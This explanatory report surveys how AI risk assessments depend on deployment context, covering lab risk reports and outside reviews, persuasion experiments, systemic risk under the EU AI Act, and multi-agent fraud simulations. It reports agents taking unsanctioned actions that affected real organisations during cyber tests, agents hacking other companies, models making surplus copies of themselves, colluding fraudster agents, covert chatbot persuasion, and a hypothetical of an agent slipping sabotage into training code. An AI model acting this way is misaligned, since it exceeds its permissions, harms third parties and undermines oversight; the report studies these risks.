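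A risk assessment needs more than an accurate list of the model's affordances. AISI deliberately gave models internet access in some of its tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

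Newer models seem to behave better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is difficult to predict what they would do on a real network.

### Why a finding of low risk can expire

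Anthropic assesses its systems against the usage threshold in periodic risk reports. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the period up to July 15. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February, as The Next Web noted in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also expects its safeguards to prevent catastrophe from misalignment that it already knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. It thinks customers' use of the models is less likely to lead to catastrophe than use inside the company, where the models have more access.

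Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

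METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

In METR's reading, the finding of low risk depends mostly on limited capabilities, and those are changing fast. If several layers each supported the finding, one could fail without much consequence. METR had also agreed, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), that the risk from the much weaker Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of its limited capabilities. A developer can't keep relying on that argument while it builds more capable models.

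More access can also invalidate the argument that a model is not capable enough to cause a particular harm, because access makes the harm easier to cause. Suppose skilled engineers review every change that an agent makes to the laboratory's training code. To sabotage the next model, the agent has to write a flaw subtle enough for all of them to miss. If the laboratory stops reviewing routine changes, a much cruder flaw will be enough, so the same model may be capable of sabotage that it could not have carried out before.

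Either change can happen faster than an outside review. METR published its misalignment review 97 days after the period that Anthropic's report covered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The models had been in use for nearly four months when this second review came out.

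### When permissions grow after the assessment

Stix and colleagues raise a serious objection to relying on their own framework in the long run, because limits on an agent's access may not last. These limits make the agent less useful, so companies have a commercial reason to relax them, and a cautious company may lose business to one that grants more access. War can add similar pressure. Once the limits are relaxed, an assessment made before deployment no longer describes the access the agent has.

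Each relaxation can seem reasonable at the time. Suppose the electricity company's operators have approved 1,000 of the agent's proposed actions, and none caused a serious problem. Checking them takes a lot of staff time, so a manager lets the agent act alone. But even after 1,000 actions with no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would make about 30 serious errors daily. If all 1,000 actions took place in good weather, the record is even less informative about how the agent would perform in storms.

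Stix and colleagues argue that this pressure exists but don't measure how quickly permissions grow. Anthropic's account of training Mythos 5 gives a related example. The company made one version with exercises that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle, and another without them. It chose the second, largely because employees found it much more usable, and now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. This choice was about training, not permissions, but it shows how a careful developer can give up some restraint for convenience without realising how much that restraint matters.

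The Apollo researchers go further and predict that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough capability and access to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. They think most paths from there end badly, since no system works perfectly forever. This prediction is less convincing than their practical advice, because counting paths doesn't show how probable each one is. If the chance of a disaster stayed at 1% a year, the total chance over a century would be about 63%. But if better safeguards halved the annual chance every year, the total would never exceed 2%. The prediction depends on whether safeguards improve faster than access grows, and nobody has good data on that.

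They advise repeating the assessment at set intervals and whenever the risk changes, for example when a more capable model replaces the old one or an inbox starts to receive more confidential mail. An operator could make this routine by attaching a list of the agent's permissions to each assessment and treating any addition to the list as a new deployment. The agent's requests for access need particular care, because a future system might be able to persuade a poorly informed user to grant too much.

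For AI companies, METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of the whole company more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale. By then, staff may already have given the model broad internal access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot of this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which examined misalignment risks from the agents these companies use internally. The pilot could not cover the thousands of customers who connect the same models to their own systems. When an electricity company removes an approval step, the model's developer may never find out, so the electricity company has to reassess the agent.

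## Evaluating models together with their users and institutions

Much of the harm from AI depends on how people respond to it, such as whether they believe a false answer or check it first. Sociotechnical evaluation studies a model together with its users and the institutions around it. It estimates how P and H in R(M, E) change once people use the model. An assessor can list everything an agent has access to without watching anyone use it, but sociotechnical evaluation needs experiments with volunteers, records of real use, or both.

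*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) divides safety evaluation into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, took the idea from system safety, an engineering approach that traces accidents to the way parts, people and organisations interact. Checking each component separately can be enough for a closed industrial process, but not for software that people use in ways its makers didn't plan.

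Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and they can start on the third before a model is released. Even before a new model exists, for example, economists can study how a comparable technology affected jobs.

### Misinformation at each layer

At the capability layer, evaluators measure how often a model produces falsehoods. The TruthfulQA benchmark uses open-ended questions to check for false answers that models pick up from human writing. In other tests, evaluators compare a model's statements with Wikipedia or have human raters look for a supporting source. Weidinger and colleagues give developers the main responsibility for this layer because developers know and control their models.

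An accuracy score doesn't measure whether anyone will be misled. A genuine photograph with a false caption can fool many people, while a generated video of a cat scuba diving fools nobody, even though it is false. An error rate that is acceptable in a tool for writing fiction could be unacceptable in one that summarises the news.

At the human interaction layer, researchers measure whether people believe a model's output and whether it changes what they think or do. The company that builds the application is often best placed to study this because it can see how customers use the product. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it.

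Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. However, telling the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write mock social media posts. Conversations that debunked a theory greatly improved the posts, but conversations that promoted one had little effect on them. Changes in people's beliefs therefore don't reliably predict what they will share.

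Evaluators at the systemic layer examine whether public trust in the news is falling and how much false synthetic material is in circulation. Weidinger and colleagues think governments, civic groups and other outside bodies are often best placed to do this work, because they have specialist knowledge, access to public data and reasons to consider long-term effects. The results also depend on the country, since a model's falsehoods may do less damage where people trust fact-checkers and public broadcasters.

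Causes are hard to establish at this layer because trust in the media can fall for many reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers can sometimes address this problem by comparing places. One study that Weidinger and colleagues cite compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, across places with different levels of access to a generative AI system.

### The context gap

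Weidinger and colleagues collected all the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by October 10, 2023. Most tested capability, and few tested human interaction or systemic impact, a shortage the researchers called the context gap. Their count may overstate the gap somewhat, because companies that test products on users seldom publish the results. But unpublished tests don't help a regulator or a hospital that is deciding whether to use a model.

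By 2025, the gap was widely recognised. Gandhi and colleagues noted that Microsoft and Google DeepMind both accept that harm emerges from a technology's interaction with people and social conditions. But they described pre-deployment risk assessments as "heavily and narrowly reliant on model evaluations", and called the real-world validity of those evaluations an important unresolved challenge. This is a judgement about practice rather than a new count, so it doesn't show how much the gap has narrowed since 2023.

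Progress probably varies by risk. The uplift trials described earlier and several large studies of persuasion are human interaction evaluations. Persuasion is now one of the few risks with good evidence from both controlled experiments and ordinary use.

### Persuasion in a paid conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a model or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a model or a person. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

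The models moved opinion by about 13 points relative to the control group. Ordinary members of the public moved it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Forty-three of them returned after another eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI, but did not improve significantly.

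The models normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models reply at roughly the debaters' speed and length, the models' advantage disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Much of the models' measured persuasiveness therefore came from a format that let them write so much so quickly. An app that limits the length and speed of messages could make the same model less persuasive.

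The restriction seems to have worked by reducing the number of factual claims the models made. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted ones about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinion moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

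This seems to conflict with Costello's finding that requiring models to be accurate made them less able to mislead. The difference is probably due to the subject matter. Someone arguing for an ordinary policy can usually find plenty of true facts to support it, but someone arguing for a false conspiracy theory soon runs out of them. Requiring accuracy may therefore limit misinformation a lot but do little to limit political persuasion.

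In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The prompt stressed what a donation could achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues chose this prompt because of an earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which found sizable effects on political behaviour. They report that the fact-heavy conversations that change opinions best were less effective there at getting people to act. An evaluator who measures only opinions could therefore misjudge an AI's effect on donations or votes.

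Most of the persuasive effect also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations in the opinion studies. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of an older model's effect remained after one month. Both results are consistent with a gradual decline, although the studies used different models.

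### Persuasion in ordinary use

People in these experiments had agreed to a paid conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had an unmodified chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

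Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), or 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. A benchmark could not have produced the 1-point figure, because it depends on how often people bring up economic policy with a chatbot and how they respond when it disagrees.

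Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate two steps that help explain the difference. A person first has to receive a message and then has to accept it. As a simple approximation,

**average effect = share of people reached × average effect on those reached**

In a paid experiment, the share of people who encounter a chatbot's covert arguments is close to 100%. In ordinary use, it can be very small. If the arguments reached one user in ten and moved opinion in that group by 10 points, the average shift across all users would be 1 point. The average would be the same if they reached everyone and moved opinion by 1 point. The first case would be more worrying, because the chatbot could become much more influential just by raising politics more often.

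*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) gives separate evidence that how a model is used matters. Models had a large effect on opinion when researchers told them to argue for a side. The researchers found no effect in the same comparison with ordinary, informational answers, and could rule out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance to look for.

| How people encountered the model | Effect on opinion | Study |
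|---|---|---|
| Paid conversation, with long and instant replies | About 13 points on a 0–100 scale | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Paid conversation, with replies at a debater's length and speed | About 4 points less | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| One openly persuasive conversation after eight weeks of ordinary use | 21 points on a two-answer question | Velez and colleagues |
| Eight weeks of covert argument when the subject came up | 1 point on the same question | Velez and colleagues |
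| Informational answers from a model not told to argue for a side | None found | *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* |

In the table, Hackenburg's points are average movements along a scale, while Velez's are changes in the share of people who give a particular answer, so the figures don't show that the conversation in Velez's trial was more persuasive.

### How much influence would this add up to?

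Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This argument is convincing for a political campaign, which has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot, but less convincing for a company that already has millions of users.

In a hypothetical country, 50 million people use the same chatbot. If 1% of them choose to have an openly persuasive conversation and it moves opinion by 21 percentage points, about 105,000 people change their answer. If the developer covertly biases the chatbot for everyone and this moves opinion by 1 point, 500,000 people do. Weidinger and colleagues make the general point that an effect too small to detect in individual users can matter across a society.

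The 1-point figure is uncertain. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and chance could produce a difference of 0.034 standard deviations between two of them. The true effect could be zero or a few times larger than the estimate. The trial is good evidence that covert persuasion of this kind doesn't transform people's views in two months, but it doesn't show that the effect on a close election would be negligible.

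Evidence from the systemic layer is thinner. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the impressive results from studies have not translated into persuasion in the real world. Simon (2026) also thinks, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into influence. Both could be right about the present, but successful covert persuasion would be hard to notice. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold conversations with voters, though these reports don't show that the efforts are succeeding.

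### Cost, delay and privacy

Like uplift trials, studies of persuasion are expensive and slow. Hackenburg's experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and needed 295 human persuaders, including canvassers who earned £140 an hour. The tested models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were well behind the leading models by the time the final results came in.

Such studies are best used to learn about people and products, because those findings may stay useful longer than a model's score. A newer model probably won't make people ask chatbots about economic policy much more often, so the low exposure in Velez's trial may persist. An evaluator could then run cheap tests on every model and repeat the human study only when the product changes, for example when a chatbot begins to start conversations itself. This approach fails if a new model persuades in a way that the old study couldn't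 have revealed.

Privacy limits what researchers can collect and share. People tell chatbots about their health and their families, and a field trial may record all of it. AISI does not allow researchers to share transcripts with third parties, partly because they often contain personal data and partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore published 24 example conversations and the measurements they calculated from the rest. Other researchers can repeat the statistical analysis, but they can't check most of the conversations it is based on.

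Another common objection is that the evidence about causes is weak, because observing a chatbot's users rarely separates its effects from differences in who chooses to use it. Velez's trial shows that random assignment is possible outside a laboratory. But even a good trial may not predict what happens when everyone has the technology. For example, the effects of two rival campaigns with equally persuasive models might largely cancel out, and a trial of one chatbot would not show this.

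### Staged release and small field trials

The most realistic evidence tends to come after release, when it is harder to act on. Weidinger and colleagues connect this to Collingridge's dilemma, the observation that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows much about its effects. They recommend evaluating a model throughout its life and using staged release, in which a developer gives a limited group access and monitors the results before expanding it.

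A pilot can also reveal how an institution changes around a model. In the hospital from the first section, managers could try the agent on one ward and see whether nurses still check its summaries after a month in which every summary was right. Observers can also notice problems that nobody thought to test for. Weidinger and colleagues cite research in which observers embedded in a police force found that introducing an older kind of AI system had amplified unfair discrimination. But another police force or ward may respond differently.

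Small trials are also likely to miss rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000, a pilot with 3,000 people has only about a 3% chance of including even one case. The same chatbot would seriously harm about 1,000 people once it had 100 million users. Developers therefore need to monitor a product after a successful pilot and have a way to withdraw it.

Pilots expose real people to whatever risk remains, so they suit harms that are gradual and reversible, such as overreliance on a model's answers. They are a bad way to find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon. They also work only if the developer can limit access, so the developer of an open-weight model has to run any pilot on a hosted version before publishing the weights.

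## Risks that spread through markets, networks and institutions

A trial of one chatbot or a pilot on one hospital ward can't show what happens when thousands of organisations use the same model and depend on one another's services. Systemic-risk assessment tries to estimate this part of R(M, E), the risk that spreads through connected systems. An assessor needs to know which organisations use which models, who depends on whom, and how each would react to trouble elsewhere. The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" differently, which affects what developers have to assess.

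### Two meanings of systemic risk

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that trouble at one firm or in one market spreads until it disrupts the whole system. In 2008, for example, losses on American mortgages spread to banks in many countries. Engineers use the term in a similar way for power grids and other networks.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk starts from a model's capabilities. According to the text quoted by Emergo by UL, a medical device consultancy, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to things like public health, safety or fundamental rights. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from a model's developer to the companies that build on it and their customers.

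Suppose 60 small banks license the same program to forecast how much cash they will need. The program contains an error, so all 60 run short on the same morning and sell bonds. Bond prices fall, and banks that never bought the program lose money too. A financial regulator would call this risk systemic, but it falls outside the AI Act's definition because a narrow forecasting program is not a general-purpose model. Conversely, a leading model that could help one group carry out a chemical attack might pose a systemic risk under the Act even if the attack would not cause other institutions to fail.

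The legal meaning can also exclude a risk as it becomes more widespread. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's rules on this subject read "systemic risk" as covering only capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On that reading, a danger may no longer count as systemic once ordinary models pose it too, which could be when the most organisations depend on those models.

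### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk, as the Act defines it. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed. The duties are in a chapter available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market, and some steps take much more account of the deployment environment than others.

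| Step | What the developer does | How context enters |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Writes scenarios for each systemic risk it has identified | Only as far as the developer includes it, since the Code asks for an "appropriate" number and level of detail |
| Information beyond model tests | Studies incident records, rival models and forecasts, and may interview experts or affected people | Most directly, because this evidence can describe users and institutions |
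| Model evaluations | Tests the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects | Through affordances and effects |
| Risk modelling | Builds on the scenarios and the evidence gathered | Depends on what the scenarios contain |
| Risk estimation | Estimates the probability and severity of harm | Through severity, which depends on who is exposed |
| Monitoring after release | Collects feedback, incident reports and signs of misuse, and gives outside evaluators free access | Through real use, as far as the developer can observe it |

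Under a general principle in the Code, assessments should cover the system around the model, other software that may include it, and the computing power available to it, where the developer can reasonably foresee these. All three belong to the smallest scale of E. The principle doesn't mention a hospital's staffing or a country's police, although a developer could learn about both from interviews.

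The Code gives context less weight when the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. Developers must set risk tiers "in terms of model capabilities", and may add propensities or risk estimates. A company could therefore gather good evidence about fragile hospitals and still base its decision on a capability threshold alone. It must include a safety margin for uncertainty, but the Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

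The Code also requires "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues find the same gap in California's SB 53 and in the commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. A developer might simulate failures across thousands of connected companies, or might just label a risk "unlikely" with "high" impact, which is one of the Code's examples of an acceptable format. Leaving methods open makes sense because any method written into the rules in 2025 might be obsolete by now, but a regulator will find it hard to prove that a developer's method falls short of an undefined standard.

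### Enforcement in late 2026

The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models and order a developer to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice".

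The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on a more specific inquiry. The office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies, and lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By December 6, officials were assessing the two companies' replies, and formal investigations could begin that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

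These cases may clarify what a developer owes the victims of a single escaped agent. They are less likely to show how the office would judge an assessment of failures that spread between institutions, because the hacks did not set off a wider chain of failures. The office may also lack the staff to judge such an assessment. When the Commission published the Code in 2025, the experts who led its drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that nobody at the office had the job of following frontier AI developments.

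### Four ways that harm can spread

Organisations that share a model can fail together. Suppose 20 hospitals in a region each use an AI agent to schedule operations, and each agent has a 1% chance of failing on any given day (these figures are invented). If the hospitals use unrelated models, the chance that five or more agents fail on the same day is about 1 in 730,000. If they all use one model, and every failure comes from a flaw that stops all the agents at once, all 20 fail together on average one day in 100. Both cases average one agent failure every five days. But when a single hospital's agent fails, neighbouring hospitals can take its patients, which they can't do if their own agents have failed too. Real cases usually fall between these two, because organisations set up the same model differently.

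A failure can also cascade from one organisation to others, as in the blackout described earlier, even if those others use a different model or no AI at all. A payment company's agent might shut down the wrong servers, so that shops can't accept cards and then can't pay their suppliers. If each failure causes r further failures on average, the expected total, including the first, is

**1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r), for r below 1**

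If each failure causes an average of r further failures, one initial failure leads to an average total of 2 failures when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9, including the first. Once r reaches 1, failures can keep spreading until few organisations are left to fail. Closer links between companies can raise r, and so multiply the harm from the same initial mistake.

Small harms can also accumulate without producing an incident anyone would report. Suppose a hospital loses a tenth of its remaining nurses who can work on paper each year, and their replacements learn to work only with the agent. After ten years, about 35% of the original group remains. Patients may notice nothing until the agent fails, and by then the hospital is much more vulnerable than when it bought the agent.

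Feedback occurs when systems react to one another. Suppose two online shops let agents set the price of the same camera. One agent charges 5% more than its rival because its shop has better reviews, and the other charges 1% less than its rival to attract bargain hunters. Either rule is reasonable if the rival's price is fixed, but together they raise prices by about 4% per round, and after 50 rounds the camera costs almost seven times as much.

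Testing one model at a time misses most of these risks. It might reveal the flaw in the scheduling agent, but not that all 20 hospitals depend on it. The cascade depends on contracts between companies, the loss of skill takes longer than any pre-release test, and the camera's price rises only when a second agent responds. An assessor could correctly estimate the risk of every model on the market, add up the results and still miss harm that arises only when the models interact. The scenario models described earlier can't represent this many interactions either.

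A test of a single agent can reveal a warning sign without showing what it would lead to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes an experiment in which agents had to keep an online service running quickly on a cluster of computers and could copy themselves to handle extra work. Qwen-2.5-72B made more copies than the task needed in all ten trials, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did. If several agents like Qwen shared a cluster, each agent's extra copies might slow the others down and lead them to make more copies too. Finding out whether that happens would require a test with several agents.

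### A simulated fraud ring

The same report includes an early attempt to test many agents together. The researchers built a simulated social network with public posts, private messages and payments, and filled it with 100 ordinary users and ten fraudsters, all AI agents. They told the fraudsters to make as much money as possible, using scams based on 28 fraud scenarios. In a typical scam, a fraudster posted publicly to attract victims, moved the conversation to a private chat, built up trust and asked for money. The fraudsters could also message one another to plan. Qwen-2.5-32B was the model behind every ordinary user, while the researchers tried different models for the fraudsters.

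| Model playing the fraudsters | Private chats that ended in fraud | Users defrauded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, able to cooperate | 60.2% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, unable to cooperate | 35.0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.5% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0% | 4% |

Cooperation more than doubled the number of people DeepSeek-R1 defrauded. Accomplices posed as relatives or officials to make a post believable, and suggested tactics to the leader. A test based on individual conversations would have ranked Claude Sonnet 4 as more dangerous because a larger share of its private chats ended in fraud, but DeepSeek-R1 defrauded nearly four times as many users across the network. Refusals may explain part of the difference, since the related Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes refused to post a scam or join in one.

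The results also depended on how long the simulation ran. When DeepSeek-V3 controlled the fraudsters, the share of users defrauded rose from 13% after 50 steps to 18% after 100. In a network ten times larger, with the same proportion of fraudsters, the share rose from 7.4% to 16.5%. Most of the difference between the two networks had disappeared by step 100, so someone who stopped after 50 steps might have wrongly concluded that large networks are much safer.

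These percentages are not forecasts for real users. One model played all 100 potential victims, so a single weakness in that model could make them all gullible in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that the simulation may not capture all the identity checks and other obstacles on real platforms. They also gave the fraudsters their criminal goal, so the experiment shows how well agents can carry out a conspiracy but not how likely they are to start one.

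The laboratory normally places models in a green, yellow or red zone for each risk, and the zone determines how cautiously a developer should deploy them. It assigned no zone for collusion. The researchers explained that systemic risk, by which they mean risk from connected systems, also depends on people and society, so a threshold based on a model's capabilities can't cover all of it. This was the right decision, because the 41% figure applies to DeepSeek-R1 with nine accomplices, 100 copies of one victim and a particular set of platform rules, and changing any of these could alter the result.

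*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the laboratory's February update, leaves the fraud experiment unchanged. It adds observations of agents on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and finds that interacting there may not make the agents less safe. Researchers who study a live network don't have to invent its users, but they can't easily rerun events with cooperation switched off, and that comparison was the most informative part of the fraud experiment.

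### The outages of November 2026

A series of technology failures in November 2026 shows how hard it is to identify these mechanisms in real events. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report for the Associated Press on disruptions at seven organisations in seven days:

- On November 11, Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed around the world. The company partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer.
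- On November 13, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours.
- On November 16, a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and a system outage delayed United Airlines flights.
- On November 17, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had technical problems.

The US government reported "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Their timing alone is weak evidence of a link. If newsworthy outages happened independently at an average of two a week (an invented rate), seven or more would fall in the same week about once every four years. Reporters may also pay more attention to small failures after a large one, so Marriott's sign-in problem might not have made national news in a quieter month.

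The official finding is a stronger reason to rule out a single attacker than to rule out a shared pressure, such as a rush to repair software. AI had recently helped to uncover serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were hurrying to fix them after an alert in October. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the NSA outage to these repairs and told Fox News that some systems had failed to restart afterwards. The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts could be true if staff installed the repairs during planned maintenance.

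If Clayton is right, AI contributed to the outage through a chain of human decisions. An AI tool helped to find flaws, the authorities issued an alert, and NSA staff made repairs that kept a network offline. Testing the tool for dangerous behaviour would not have predicted the outage, because the tool did what its users wanted. The flaws already existed and an attacker might have found them first, so counting the outage simply as harm from AI would be misleading.

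The same explanation doesn't easily fit the other failures. Microsoft began installing its faulty fix before the October alert, so the alert can't have prompted it, and the company said AI had not caused its outage. The disruption still resembles systemic risk in the older sense, because one company's mistake interrupted work at organisations all over the world. It would not count as a systemic risk under the AI Act without a connection to a general-purpose AI model.

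Raj Rajarajan of City St George's, University of London, who is quoted in the article, expects more incidents of this kind as AI spreads, because much digital infrastructure was not built for AI's computing demands. His forecast may be correct, but to test it, researchers would need several years of outage records, including small outages, with the same questions asked about the cause of each.

### Stress tests and the modeller's assumptions

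The most common objection to simulations is that modellers choose the assumptions and the assumptions determine the results. The fraud experiment partly answers this objection. Under the same rules, Llama models defrauded between 1% and 4% of users while DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41%, so the rules did not guarantee a successful fraud ring. But the researchers also chose the victims and the platform, and both could affect every figure.

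Financial supervisors have experience with risks that spread between institutions. Since the 2008 crisis, the US Federal Reserve and other authorities have regularly tested whether large banks could survive a hypothetical recession. The supervisor specifies a shock, such as a sharp rise in unemployment and a fall in house prices, and checks whether each bank would have enough capital left after its losses. Testing each bank separately can miss the effects that banks have on one another. In an exercise published in 2024, the Bank of England addressed this by studying how about 50 firms, including banks, insurers and hedge funds, would affect one another as they reacted to a market shock.

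Supervisors could use a similar exercise to study a shared AI model. Suppose three banks can each absorb €8 billion of losses, and a shock costs each of them €5 billion. Tested separately, they all survive with €3 billion to spare. Now suppose all three follow the same model's recommendation to sell bonds. Each bank's sales push prices down and cost every bank another €1.5 billion. The extra losses come to €4.5 billion per bank, so all three fail.

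The €1.5 billion is an assumption, and if it were €0.9 billion, all three banks would survive. The simulation is still useful because it shows that the result changes at €1 billion. A supervisor can then look for evidence about that figure in records of past bond sales. The supervisor can also use the simulation to compare remedies. If the banks survive at every plausible value as long as one of them uses a different model, the supervisor can recommend a mix of models without knowing the exact figure.

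This reply works only for assumptions the modeller knows about and can vary. Like a scenario model, a simulation can leave out an entire route by which harm spreads, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence than an alarming one. Someone modelling AI's effect on outages in 2025 might have included AI-assisted attacks but not failed repairs to flaws that AI had found. Records of real failures can help modellers find missing routes, provided organisations report accurately what went wrong.

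A lack of data is another obstacle to stress-testing AI. Bank supervisors can make banks disclose what they own and whom they owe. The AI Office can question the developers of general-purpose models, but a developer may not know which hospitals or banks depend on its model through another company's software. A realistic stress test would have to start with information from those organisations about which models they rely on, directly or through suppliers, and how long they could operate without them.

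## Measuring how much harm a society can absorb

Societal resilience is a society's capacity to withstand, respond to and recover from harm. For example, a hospital's own backups determine how long it can work without its AI system. After that, its patients depend on conditions elsewhere in the country, such as whether other hospitals have free beds and whether enough engineers know how to rebuild a network. Measuring societal resilience mainly helps to estimate H in R(M, E), the harm that follows once a scenario has happened, although some of the same conditions also affect how likely the scenario is. An assessor needs national statistics, surveys and international indexes, but no access to a model.

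### Vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity

Nobody can observe a country's resilience directly before a disaster, so disaster researchers use indicators, which are measurable signs of it, such as the number of hospital beds per person. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework from Gandhi and colleagues applies this approach to AI. It sorts indicators into three groups:

- Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society more likely to suffer harm. Heavy reliance on online services is an example for cyberattacks, and poor public health is one for biological attacks. Poverty and a weak state count for both.
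- Coping capacity covers what a society can use in the immediate aftermath. For cyberattacks, this includes security professionals and a national team that coordinates the response. For biological attacks, it includes disease surveillance, trained first responders and stockpiles of medicine.
- Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce risk over years. A government might train more security specialists, or require companies that make synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences.

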